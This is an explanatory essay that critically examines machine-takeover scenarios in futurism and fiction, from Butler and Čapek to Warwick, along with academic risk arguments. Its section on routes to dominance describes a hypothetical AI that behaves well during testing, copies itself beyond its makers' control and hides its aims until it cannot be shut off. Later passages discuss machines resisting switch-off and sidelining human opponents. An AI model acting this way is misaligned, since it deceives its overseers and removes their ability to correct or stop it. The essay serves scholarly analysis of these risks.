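# Robot Dominance and Human Disempowerment Scenarios in Popular Futurism: What They Assume and How They Have Been Criticised

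## What a machine-dominance scenario claims

A machine-dominance scenario is an account of a future in which machines, rather than people, decide what happens to humanity. Writers have published such accounts since the nineteenth century. The English novelist Samuel Butler speculated in 1863 that machines might evolve past their makers, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", depicted a revolt of artificial workers. Newspapers took up the theme when the first electronic computers appeared in the 1940s. Oxford University Press (2018) recounts on its blog that they expected thinking machines to make many essential workers redundant and to leave the rest as button-pushers serving an "aristocracy of super-minds". One article suggested that humans might become extinct.

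Today the idea circulates in books, essays, podcasts and open letters. The people who voice it, some of whom run AI companies, agree on the outcome but on little else. Some expect a violent or deceitful takeover, while others describe a slow, nonviolent surrender of control. Critics are also divided. Some doubt that anyone can build such machines, some accept that the machines could be built but deny that they would have any reason to rule, and others object to telling the story whether or not it could come true.

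### Popular futurism

Most of these accounts belong to popular futurism, which consists of books, essays and scenarios that present a future to a general audience as a serious forecast or warning. This distinguishes them from fiction. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defence computer takes over the world, but the film does not claim that this will happen, so it cannot be mistaken. *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, makes the same distinction: the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others who warn about AI are talking about the real world. Such claims can be wrong, and the people who make them should give reasons for them.

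Forecasts and fiction can overlap, though. In *What we talk about when we talk about The Future*, Karpf identifies four genres of futurist rhetoric: those of the pundit, the professional optimist, the Cassandra and the science-fiction author. A writer on machine dominance can combine two of them by telling a forecast as a story.

Slaughter (2004), in *Beyond the Mundane*, ranks "pop futurism" below social-scientific and critical work on the future, and complains that pop futurists seldom ask what will stay the same and leave out social relations. Any machine-dominance scenario can be checked for these omissions. If machines improve a thousandfold while courts, armies and markets stand still, the forecast is incomplete. The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds that popular books on robotics and AI repeat the pattern of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing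 (estrangement from this world, longing for a heavenly one, purified bodies to live in it), now with the authority of science behind it. This resemblance does not make a forecast false, but it is a reason to ask whether the forecast rests on evidence or on the pattern.

Technical risk analysis has a different audience and form. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. Readers who disagree can point to the number they would change. Stories don't set out their assumptions this way, and a reader following the plot can miss a gap in the argument.

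Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much of their arguments people leave unstated in public discussion. They used several language models to analyse the arguments for 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often covers AI. In 76 per cent of cases, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Guests stated 95 per cent of their forecasts but left out about a third of their causal claims. The models had to infer the unstated premises, and two human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but listeners still heard predictions more reliably than the mechanisms behind them.

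### Three routes to dominance

These scenarios end in disempowerment, the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not people survive. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes domination, in which machines hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build a decent life, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity has no influence on the course of civilisation. People could live comfortably and still be disenfranchised. Disenfranchisement is the closest of the three to what most of the scenarios describe.

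Scenarios reach that endpoint by three routes. In a *seizure*, machines take power against human resistance or by deceit. A deceptive system behaves well under testing, copies itself to computers its makers do not control, and shows its aims only when nobody can switch it off.

In a *drift* scenario, people hand over decisions to AI systems step by step until they cannot take them back. Ministries, banks and military commands let the systems decide because the systems are faster, and after some years no official understands the decisions well enough to overrule them.

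In a *displacement* scenario, machines outcompete people for work and resources without intending harm. The roboticist Hans Moravec described an extreme version. According to Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies*, Moravec expected computers to surpass human minds within a few decades, and people to upload their minds into robot bodies to stay competitive.

The routes combine easily, with drift making a later seizure easier. When Bales sketches the case for a seizure, it begins with systems that people have already placed in the economy and the military.

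Rule by a few people through machines is often mistaken for machine dominance. An example would be a junta whose drones never refuse an order. Most of humanity loses its say here too, but the machines obey and a few people still make the decisions. The distinction matters for any remedy, because more obedient machines would make a machine takeover less likely but the junta stronger. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also separates human from machine intent. It classifies imagined AI catastrophes that kill nearly everyone by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether the intent was that of a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself.

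### The five premises

A complete scenario needs five premises.

1. Machines become capable enough for the part the story gives them.
2. Something makes them act against human interests, or makes their indifference harmful.
3. Their ability turns into power over the physical world.
4. People fail to stop the process in time.
5. The result is permanent.

Machine-dominance scenarios usually describe AI capability as superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Many authors have it arise through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability in which each generation of systems helps to design a better one in less time. Bales notes that diminishing returns could break that loop. A deeper objection is that intelligence includes learning, reasoning, language and much else, and these may not add up to a single quantity that one system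 has more of than another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, take the objection seriously and reply that the danger may not depend on superintelligence. Millions of systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled weapons and large parts of the economy.

The second premise concerns motive. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Carlsmith describes the underlying idea as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A misaligned agent can do harm without hating anyone, for instance if it gathers money and computing power as instrumental goals, or means to some other end. Stories in which the machine resents its makers involve anthropomorphism, which means attributing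 human motives or feelings to something that may lack them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object that such stories add assumptions that the mechanisms of harm do not require. They also firmly reject the inference that every capable system must seek power or resist interference.

The next claim is that a highly capable machine would gain power. To do so, a brilliant program in a data centre would still have to obtain energy, factories, or people who will follow its instructions. Bales argues that most writers on takeover have tried to show that AI systems might gain vast power, but few have asked whether people would lose theirs as a result. Having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales uses an example from earlier work on power, in which a basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. He concludes that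 the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, for which the case is so far speculative.

The last two premises separate a disaster from a machine-dominance scenario. A financial collapse or regional war leaves people who can rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate argument at each step, including an argument that recovery fails. Their paper is a conceptual exercise and offers no probabilities, but they are right to ask for these arguments, and much of the dispute over particular scenarios is about whether an author has supplied them.

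Not every route requires every premise. Seizure requires all five at full strength. Drift requires no hostile motive or conquest, because people hand over the passwords, budgets and legal authority themselves, and each handover looks sensible to those who make it. It does not require superintelligence either, but it does require permanence. Delegation alone proves little while people keep the right and the means to reverse it, so an author who describes a drift has to explain why nobody takes the decisions back from machines that are not fighting to keep them.

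The displacement scenario also doesn't require hostile machines, but it does require more capable ones, which can do nearly all paid work, including physical work, more cheaply than people. Its version of the fourth premise is that people fail to agree to stop. Cappelen and colleagues describe this obstacle when they discuss a ban on AI research. Developers are in a race, each gains by continuing, and a halt would need the whole world to consent. In the junta scenario, the second premise is no longer a claim about machines, because the rulers supply the motive.

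A route requires all its premises to be true, so adding a premise can never make the story more probable, even if the story becomes more vivid. If a reader gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows the same vulnerability in Carlsmith's chain of premises. It restates his premises and lists many ways to object, including a closer look at which notion of disempowerment the argument uses.

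Cappelen and colleagues reverse the calculation by asking how humanity might survive. They find four ways: science hits a barrier, humanity bans the research, the machines' goals keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Destruction requires all four to fail. A reader who gives each an even chance of failing, once the earlier ones have failed, is left with a 6 per cent chance of destruction, which is still a serious risk. This approach shifts the burden of proof to the sceptic, and it works only if the list is complete. A future in which many powerful systems keep one another in check does not fit easily into any of the four, and leaving out such possibilities makes the estimated chance of destruction too high. The list also has no separate place for the third premise, because Cappelen and colleagues define "extremely powerful" systems as those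 with the capabilities needed to threaten human survival. Anyone who doubts that intelligence leads to power therefore has to raise that doubt before estimating the chances.

### Where uprising stands among the hopes and fears

Machine dominance is only one of the things people imagine about intelligent machines. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

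| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: the loss of one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

Control links the hopes for AI to the fears about it. The wish for power is paired with the fear of an uprising, since people want AI as a weapon or an instrument of rule and then fear that it will turn on its owners. In a lecture at Cambridge, Dihal argues that hopes and fears are paired because the humanlike qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes would also let it choose not to.

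The scheme's uprising category corresponds to seizure and its obsolescence category to displacement, but it has no category for drift. The omission became visible in *Scary Robots*, in which Cave, Coughlan and Dihal used the scheme to survey 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Their statement for obsolescence combined over-reliance on machines with the replacement of people in jobs and relationships. For uprising, 44 per cent of respondents had come across the idea, 45 per cent felt concerned about it and 30 per cent thought it likely to come true. However, the statement they judged was that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". It does not mention revolt, so a respondent who agreed could have had any of the three routes in mind. The scheme also describes Anglophone Western narratives, so it may not apply to other traditions.

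According to Reviews in History, Dihal holds that the uprising story reflects accounts from long before computing of people who were used as tools, and that it has little to do with the state of the technology.

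## Butler and Čapek: machine evolution and the revolt of artificial workers

Samuel Butler was a twenty-seven-year-old sheep farmer in New Zealand when he described how machines might come to rule people. He had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, and in late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue about it in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on machines and evolution in nineteenth-century thought, one speaker defends Darwin and the other attacks him. On 13 June 1863 *The Press* printed Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, in which he applied Darwin's theory to machinery.

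### Butler's argument

Butler begins by tracing all machinery back to the lever. Some machines, he writes, still have useless parts inherited from earlier ones, as animals have rudimentary organs. People copy the designs that serve them and drop the rest, which shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. The watch, in his account, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction.

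Butler then contrasts the "gigantic strides" machines have made with the slow change in animals and plants. Engineers also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expects this power to do for machines what intellect did for humanity. He concludes that people are building their own successors.

Butler describes a comfortable future in which people would be to machines what dogs and horses are to people. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need them for feeding, repair and construction. Butler thinks this servitude has already begun, because every day more people tend machines or spend their lives improving them. He therefore calls for the destruction of every machine, and he takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that people are already slaves.

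That last step, from dependence to rule, is weak, because people can depend on something without being ruled by it. No modern country could give up wheat, for example. Butler also admits that machines depend on people, and if people select machines for their usefulness, the result would naturally be better servants. He has to explain why people would keep improving machines after the improvements had stopped being good for people.

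Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) follows a traveller who finds a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. Three chapters present "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. In it, a professor argues that machines cannot struggle for existence themselves but have people to do it for them. Manufacturers who keep poor machinery lose to rivals who buy better, so each has a reason to improve machines, whatever the result for people in general. He thinks the change is too gradual to provoke resistance, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". By then, giving up machines would be deadly, and he reckons that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every tool and all their clothing at once.

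The professor also answers two objections. The first is that machines aren't conscious. He replies that molluscs have little consciousness, yet greater consciousness developed from such beginnings. The second is that machines cannot reproduce. He replies that nobody denies red clover has a reproductive system, even though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and that people could help machines reproduce in the same way.

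Butler provided a model both for scenarios in which people gradually come to depend on machines and for those in which machines replace them. In his account, people who decline to adopt machines lose out to competitors who do. The mathematician Alan Turing referred to *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture when he suggested that machines would eventually take control, and the computer scientist Bill Joy took up the theme of dependence on machines in a 2000 essay.

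The argument does not establish its fifth premise, permanence. The professor shows that giving up all tools at once would be fatal, but nobody has to give up all of them. In the novel, the Erewhonians destroy only the machines invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they settle on by haggling, and go on living with the older ones. They succeed in reversing course, despite a civil war and the loss of a great deal of knowledge, so Butler's plot contradicts his claim that it is too late to stop.

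### Machines as limbs

Butler included a reply to the professor in the same book, in which a second Erewhonian writer argues that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. Other animals carry all their limbs with them, while a human being, whom he calls a "machinate mammal", leaves many of his elsewhere. A spade, for example, lengthens the forearm. A rich man who can command a train or a steamship has more limbs than a poor man, and the writer considers him a more highly organised creature.

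On this view, machines are extra human limbs, so there is no second race that could succeed humanity. Depending on them is no more alarming than depending on legs. The remaining question is political and concerns who owns the most powerful machines, as in the junta scenario.

The reply works well for a spade, which does nothing until someone picks it up, but less well for the self-regulating machines that worried Butler in 1863. A limb cannot carry on with a task after its owner has changed his mind, but an automatic system may, either because nobody can reach the switch or because its instructions did not provide for the change. The competition argument also still holds, because if firms must keep adding new limbs to stay in business, the limbs can end up determining how their owners live.

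### How seriously Butler meant it

There are good reasons to read the professor's treatise as satire. The inhabitants of Erewhon study at Colleges of Unreason, and after the machine chapters a prophet argues for the rights of animals and a philosopher extends them to vegetables. The 1863 letter also has jokes about courtship between steam engines.

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought Butler was ridiculing Darwin. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied it, professed "the most profound admiration" for Darwin, and described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He hinted at a target but would not name it. In a letter to Darwin in May 1872, he identified the target as Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity. He also told Darwin that he had first developed the machine idea just for fun.

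That statement is strong evidence about the warning, but it does not cover all of Butler's writing on machines. In his 1901 preface, he recalled a second newspaper article that treated machines "from a different point of view". This article became the passage on limbs, which replies to the warning. Butler took the reply more seriously than the warning, and said that its view of machines led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he believed "to be quite sound".

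Butler's irony still leaves open whether the argument about competition is correct. He could draw a bad analogy between steam engines and animals and, in passing, correctly describe how competition makes people adopt machines. But anyone who cites him as a prophet of machine rule is mistaken about what he believed, so the competition argument has to be judged on its merits rather than on his authority.

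### What Čapek's robots are for

Unlike Butler, the Czech writer Karel Čapek imagined a battle between humans and their artificial workers, in his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. He wrote it in 1920, and a shortened stage version reached English readers in 1923. His robots are made of an artificial living substance, not metal. The factory mixes this substance, mills the robots' nerves and bones, and sells them as workers who look human and last about twenty years.

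Two inventors developed the robots in Čapek's play. Old Rossum wanted to make a real human being to prove God unnecessary, and after ten years he produced a creature that lived for three days. His successor, the engineer young Rossum, left out whatever a worker could do without, such as playing the piano or enjoying a walk, because these don't help anyone weave or count. Harry Domin, the factory's general manager, explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, with the fewest requirements.

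The managers quote prices throughout the first act. A robot costs $150, fully dressed, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, and any manufacturer who refuses to buy will go out of business. Domin admits that every worker in the world will lose his job. He expects goods to become almost free within ten years, and people to live only to perfect themselves.

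When the second act opens ten years later, American workers have smashed robots, and people have given the robots guns to use against the workers. Governments have since bought robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that robot troops have killed 700,000 citizens in the Balkans, evidently on their commander's orders. People have stopped having children. Dr Gall, the factory's head of research, can explain this only by saying that people are becoming superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want larger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering robots. Asked whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, Gall says nobody has the courage, because it is more convenient to let robots do the work.

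In the play, displacement is well advanced before any robot disobeys. Robots then quickly seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. The managers on the island relax when the mail boat arrives exactly on time, because they take this as proof that people are still in charge. The boat carries only leaflets ordering robots everywhere to kill all human beings, spare the factories and return to work.

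The robots leave one man alive, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands. They cannot make more robots, since Domin's wife Helena burned the only copies of the formula in the hope of closing the factory, and Alquist cannot reconstruct it. Eight million robots die in the first year, and the rest expect to be gone within twenty years. At the end Alquist finds two robots who would each die for the other, and he calls them Adam and Eve.

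### What turns the robots against people

Čapek's characters disagree about the cause of the revolt. Gall blames himself because he secretly made a few hundred robots more irritable and more human. Helena had asked him to do it, thinking that robots who resembled people would not hate them. Domin answers that nobody hates man more than man does. One of the altered robots, Radius, has read everything in the factory library. He tells Helena that he wants no master and wishes to be "master over people", and he later leads the attack.

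Busman, the business manager, dismisses Gall's confession as irrelevant because there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. He blames the revolt on the number of robots, which he attributes to demand, something the management never controlled. Gall also blames the European governments that taught robots to fight, and Alquist blames everyone who sought profit or progress.

Of these explanations, only Gall's gives the robots a motive. Busman's and the complaint about governments explain why they had the power to win, and Gall's remark about convenience explains why nobody stopped production. This makes *R.U.R.* a fuller account of how robots could seize power than most of its imitations, but their motive arises by accident. Before Gall's experiment, the robots showed no desires, apart from occasional fits that the managers treated as a mechanical fault. Čapek gives no reason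 why an unaltered robot would want to rule, and when Radius has to justify the killing, he appeals to human example: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings."

As a safety measure, Domin proposes a factory in every country, making "National Robots" of different colours and languages who will hate one another and so never unite against humanity. His plan is an early version of the hope that many powerful systems would keep one another in check, but the robots revolt before anyone builds the first factory.

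Čapek did not offer any of this as a forecast. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes his explanation from the London *Saturday Review*: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." Čapek called this the comedy of science. He said that old Rossum represented nineteenth-century materialism and young Rossum the modern scientist, who wants to manufacture things rather than prove anything. Jordan adds that the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War had appalled Čapek, and reads the play as an attack on measuring human worth by industrial efficiency.

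Čapek also thought that his critics paid too much attention to the robots. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton took part in a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. He added that Domin is right that technology frees people from drudgery, that Alquist is right that it demoralises them, and that the robots are right too. On his account, the disaster happens because several reasonable people pursue good ends as fast as they can, which is closer to Butler's professor than the battle scenes suggest.

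### Asimov's objection

By the 1930s the revolt had become a stock plot in magazine fiction. The American writer Isaac Asimov was tired of it and considered *R.U.R.* a terribly bad play. He gave the name "Frankenstein complex" to the fear that any artificial being must turn on its maker. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he argued on engineering grounds that people who make dangerous things also make them safe. They put handles on knives, banisters on stairs and insulation on electric wires, and he saw no reason why the makers of robots should be an exception.

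The Three Laws of Robotics are the safety device in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He first stated them in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

The objection is fair against a story in which revolt simply happens, but the laws make large assumptions about engineering. They assume that a designer can build in a rule of conduct that the machine cannot break. The machine must also be able to recognise human beings and harm, and to foresee the results of its actions and of doing nothing. Every manufacturer must install the same laws, and no customer may have them removed.

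Asimov based many of his plots on failures of these assumptions. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The order conflicts with the robot's unusually strong Third Law, so it circles the pool while two men run out of time. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), the customer has had part of the First Law removed because it interfered with the work.

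Asimov's comparison with knives holds only where the buyer wants the safe product. In Čapek's earlier play *R.U.R.*, governments buy robots to fight, and a robot that could not injure a human being would be useless to them. Asimov's laws are also meant to be unbreakable, whereas developers train present AI models on examples and feedback, then test how they behave. Developers can train a model to follow a written rule and measure how often it does so, but this does not make the rule unbreakable.

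Robots could disempower humanity even if they obeyed Asimov's laws. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that obey the First Law manage the world economy. They conclude that humanity will come to harm if it runs its own affairs, so they quietly move their opponents out of positions of influence. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin is pleased, but humanity has lost its say over its future without any violence or violation of the laws.

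### Revolt as a story about slavery

Much in *R.U.R.* supports Dihal's view that uprising stories descend from accounts of people whom others used as tools. Jordan traces "robot" to the Czech *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, and to a Slavic root that means "slave". When Helena says that her town council engaged some robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her, saying that it bought them. She represents a humanitarian league that wants to free the robots, much as abolitionists wanted to free slaves, and the managers laugh at her. Domin later says that he wanted an aristocracy "nourished by millions of mechanical slaves".

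In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the managers treat a robot's disobedience as a breakdown and send it to the stamping mill, while Helena suspects a revolt. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright had similarly classified enslaved people's wish to run away as a disease.

Class is just as visible in the play. Čapek wrote it three years after the Russian Revolution, and the robots' leaflet, which is addressed to robots throughout the world and describes man as a parasite, reads like a workers' manifesto. The play also raises race through the National Robots, whom Domin plans to divide by colour and language.

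Literary scholars have extended the reading beyond this play. In *The Sound of Culture* (2016), Louis Chude-Sokei discusses both Butler and Čapek and argues that Western writers came to imagine machines through ideas they already held about race and slavery. Gregory Hampton compares fictional robots with enslaved people in the United States in *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015). In both cases, the owner wants a worker with human abilities but denies that the worker is human.

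This reading explains features of these stories that the state of technology cannot. Writers described a robot revolt decades before anyone could build a useful robot, so they must have taken the pattern from somewhere else. The reading also explains why the machines have a human shape and why they feel resentment, which an engineer would have no reason to build in. It explains the divided sympathies of *R.U.R.* as well, since an audience that sees slaves on stage will partly want them to win.

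A fear can have a discreditable origin and still be correct, so the history of the story does not settle whether a machine could take power. A slaveholder's guilty imagination might explain why Čapek's audience believed in Radius, but it has no bearing on what a particular system can do, what it controls, or whether governments should hand their armies to machines.

The history of slavery is equally poor evidence in the other direction. Enslaved people rebelled because they were people, with families and lives that their owners had taken from them, and nobody can assume that a machine has anything comparable to lose. The reading therefore weakens one argument for the second premise, the idea that a capable servant will naturally come to hate its master, but it does not affect the argument from instrumental goals.

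## Warwick and de Garis: two researchers who predicted machine rule

In the 1990s two working researchers, Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis, began to present machine rule as a serious forecast, whereas Butler had developed his warning for fun and Čapek had written for the stage. Warwick was professor of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, at the University of Reading in England, where his group built small mobile robots. De Garis, an Australian computer scientist, tried to build artificial brains in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. Both spoke with an engineer's authority and gave figures that readers can now check.

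### Warwick's case

Warwick's publisher gave *March of the Machines* (1997) the subtitle *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*. The day after it came out, Warwick summarised his case in a British weekly for academics, in *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He argues that people rule the earth because they are more intelligent than other animals, many of which are stronger or faster, and that people will lose this position once machines become more intelligent than they are. Machines may never be conscious or think as people do, he writes, but they have other advantages, such as intelligence spread over a network.

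Warwick accepts that intelligence alone would not be enough for a machine to take control. If a superhuman with a thousand times the normal brain power were born, he writes, people could put it in concrete boots and drop it into the Thames. A network with no physical means of acting could at most run the banks, the stock exchange and trade. He thinks the danger begins when armed forces connect such a network to missiles and pilotless aircraft. A system that can decide for itself might fire first, especially if the enemy has one too. Switching it off during a war would leave its own side defenceless, and he argues that people depend on the Internet too much to switch that off at all.

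In the book, Warwick also argues that people would hand over so much because automation is profitable for firms and an arms race pushes each side to give its weapons more autonomy. He thinks some machines that modify themselves will acquire a motive, something like a will to survive, and that these machines will last because they are harder to turn off. He expects people to end up as slaves, farm animals or pets. Andrew (1999), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the revised edition, notes that Warwick even imagines machines hunting people for sport and staging gladiatorial combats.

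Warwick's own Thames example shows that a far greater intellect can be helpless, and that the machines in his account get their power from the weapons and networks people give them. This part of his case applies Butler's argument about competition to missiles, and it doesn't depend on any machine wanting to rule.

His argument about survival is weaker. Natural selection needs variants that reproduce without a breeder choosing them, but people decide which machines to copy, and owners would normally return a robot that resisted being switched off. The argument works better for software that spreads by itself, such as a computer worm. His idea of human farms has even less support. People keep cattle for food, but Warwick does not explain what a machine would get from a human that it could not get more easily from another machine.

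### The dates

The publisher claimed on the jacket of the 1997 edition of *March of the Machines* that robots already had the brain power of insects, would have that of cats within five years, and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years. In its description of the book, the publisher made the bolder claim that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. Warwick gave The Independent later dates, predicting a computer that matches some human thinking abilities within fifty years and a takeover that could begin by the end of the twenty-first century.

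| Prediction | Due | Robot bodies by 2026 | Software by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain power of a cat | 2002 | Missed | No agreed test |
| As intelligent as humans | 2007 | Missed | Missed |
| More intelligent than humans | 2007 to 2047 | Not yet | Ahead of most people at many tasks, but not at all of them |
| A computer matches some human thinking abilities | 2040s | Does not apply | Met |
| Machines could begin to take over | 2100 | Open | Open |

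In 2002, when the cat-level robot was due, iRobot launched the Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner that found its way around a room largely by bumping into things. The roboticists Aylett and Vargas report in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon* that people who are asked whether they have met a robot usually describe a vacuum cleaner or a lawnmower. Robots have become much better at particular physical skills. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported in April 2026 that a table-tennis robot built by Sony AI had beaten elite human players. But no robot has a cat's range of skills, which includes hunting, climbing, and finding its way around a strange house.

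Software has gone much further. Language models now write working programs, solve difficult mathematical problems and do well in professional exams. Anyone who dismissed Warwick in 1997 because computers would never do such things was mistaken. The difference between the two columns matters for his argument because he predicted a new race of robots and pictured machines that could herd people. Seeing, walking and handling objects are easy for people but have been harder to automate than much of what people learn at university. A program that can reason but has no capable body depends on people for power, repairs and new hardware, much as Butler's machines did.

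Warwick's ten-to-fifty-year forecast runs until 2047, a range so wide that the forecast could hardly have failed within his career. The University of Illinois Press later dropped the claim about ruling the world from the cover of *March of the Machines*, giving its 2004 paperback the subtitle *The Breakthrough in Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the reviewers objected to

John Durant, who reviewed the book in the New Statesman in April 1997, complained of anthropomorphism, and his main example was a passage on chess. In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a world champion in a game under normal competition rules, but it lost the match to Garry Kasparov (The Dartmouth, *Brave New World*, 1996). Warwick wrote that the computer had let Kasparov win the series after showing him in the first game who was really the better player. Durant found many such passages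 and could not tell how seriously Warwick meant them. Warwick's description of his work to Salon (1999), "It's like creating science fiction," did not settle the question.

Durant was right about Deep Blue, which calculated chess moves and had no notion of a reputation or of Kasparov's feelings. It won the rematch in May 1997, two months after Warwick's book appeared, so Warwick had judged the machine's prospects well but invented a motive for its earlier defeat. In *AI as Sport* (1997), the computer scientist John McCarthy called the victory the culmination of 22 years of engineering. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, in *IBM's Chess Players*, describe a picture of a man who keeps discarding statements about what only humans can do, taken from a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The discarded statements are evidence that machines have gained new abilities, but not that they want anything.

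Durant also wrote that computers are expressions of human power, because "we use the machines; they don't use us." That was a fair description of computers in 1997. It is less clearly true now that people give AI agents long tasks and look only at the results, though people still choose the tasks. Finally, Durant asked why Warwick kept doing cybernetic research if he believed his own thesis.

Don Braben, in New Scientist, objected that Warwick never defines intelligence, although everything in the book depends on it. Andrew objected more specifically that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it nearly true by definition that more intelligent machines will dominate. The claim then gives no information about whether a program that outscores people at mathematics will rule them. Warwick later offered a fuller account of intelligence, but it made his forecast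 harder to state. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review of his next book, *QI*, he came to define intelligence as subjective and multi-dimensional, and rejected the idea that a single number could measure it. On that definition, a machine can be far ahead of people in some respects and behind in others, as today's software is, and nobody can name the day it overtakes them.

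In 2000 the Russian physiologists V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva argued in *Human Physiology* that machines are man-made human organs and cannot surpass people because they only extend what people do. The second Erewhonian writer in Butler's novel makes much the same argument, treating machines as limbs. Machines that regulate themselves are a problem for both versions. Medvedev and Aldasheva added that people would program AI systems to share human goals, and that the occasional failure would be no worse than a human maniac. This assumes that engineers can write goals into a machine, which they cannot yet do reliably. It also assumes that failures would happen one at a time, but a fault in an AI model is present in every copy.

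Their better argument, which Andrew reached separately, is that if some machines rebelled, people could use other machines against them. Warwick compares a brain, which cannot grow, with a network, which can. Andrew replies that the fair comparison is between a breakaway group of machines and people working with the machines that remain loyal, and he considers a takeover less likely when the two sides are compared this way. The argument fails if the loyal machines share the rebels' fault, or if the rebels strike before anyone notices. Even so, anyone who describes a machine takeover still has to explain what the other machines are doing during it.

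Andrew still took the book's warning seriously. He thought people were capable of persisting in a disastrous course while nominally in control, and he worried that they would rely on machines that seemed dependable until an unforeseen fault appeared. His main example was the failure of financial systems predicted for the turn of the millennium. It did not happen, partly because governments and companies had spent heavily on repairs, so his example showed that people can deal with their dependence on a machine in time when they know the date it is due to fail.

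### Merging with the machines

Warwick's own answer was for people to become partly machine. In 1998 he had an electronic capsule implanted in his arm that let him control his computer from a distance. According to Salon, The Guardian called the experiment "a stunt in cybernetics". At first he did not expect links between people and computers to save anyone. *Professor Cyborg.. and the Matrix dilemma rebutted by Donaldson*, a 1999 message to an Internet mailing list, reports a critic named Donaldson as saying that people would merge with computers, which would keep them on a more equal footing. Warwick thought the computers would have taken over by then. A year later, in *QI*, he presented becoming cyborgs, part human and part machine, as the only hope.

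Donaldson had also objected that intelligence does not automatically bring a desire to take over, a point later writers on superintelligence have debated at length. If he is right, people have less reason to merge with machines. Warwick's proposal keeps his original premise that the most intelligent beings rule, and tries to make people part of that group.

In 2002 surgeons connected the nerves in Warwick's arm to an array of tiny pins that could carry signals in both directions. Warwick had suggested that signals sent through these nerves could imitate the effect of bourbon or coffee. In a scathing newspaper review, *I, Cyborg, by Kevin Warwick*, Arthur (2002) pointed out that those drinks act by changing the chemistry of the brain. Arthur also predicted that in 2050 "neither you nor I will be a cyborg." So far, brain implants have served medical purposes. Times Higher Education mentions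 a stroke patient in Atlanta who could already move a cursor by thought in 2000. Paralysed people have since used implants to type and to speak through a computer, but nobody has used one to become more intelligent.

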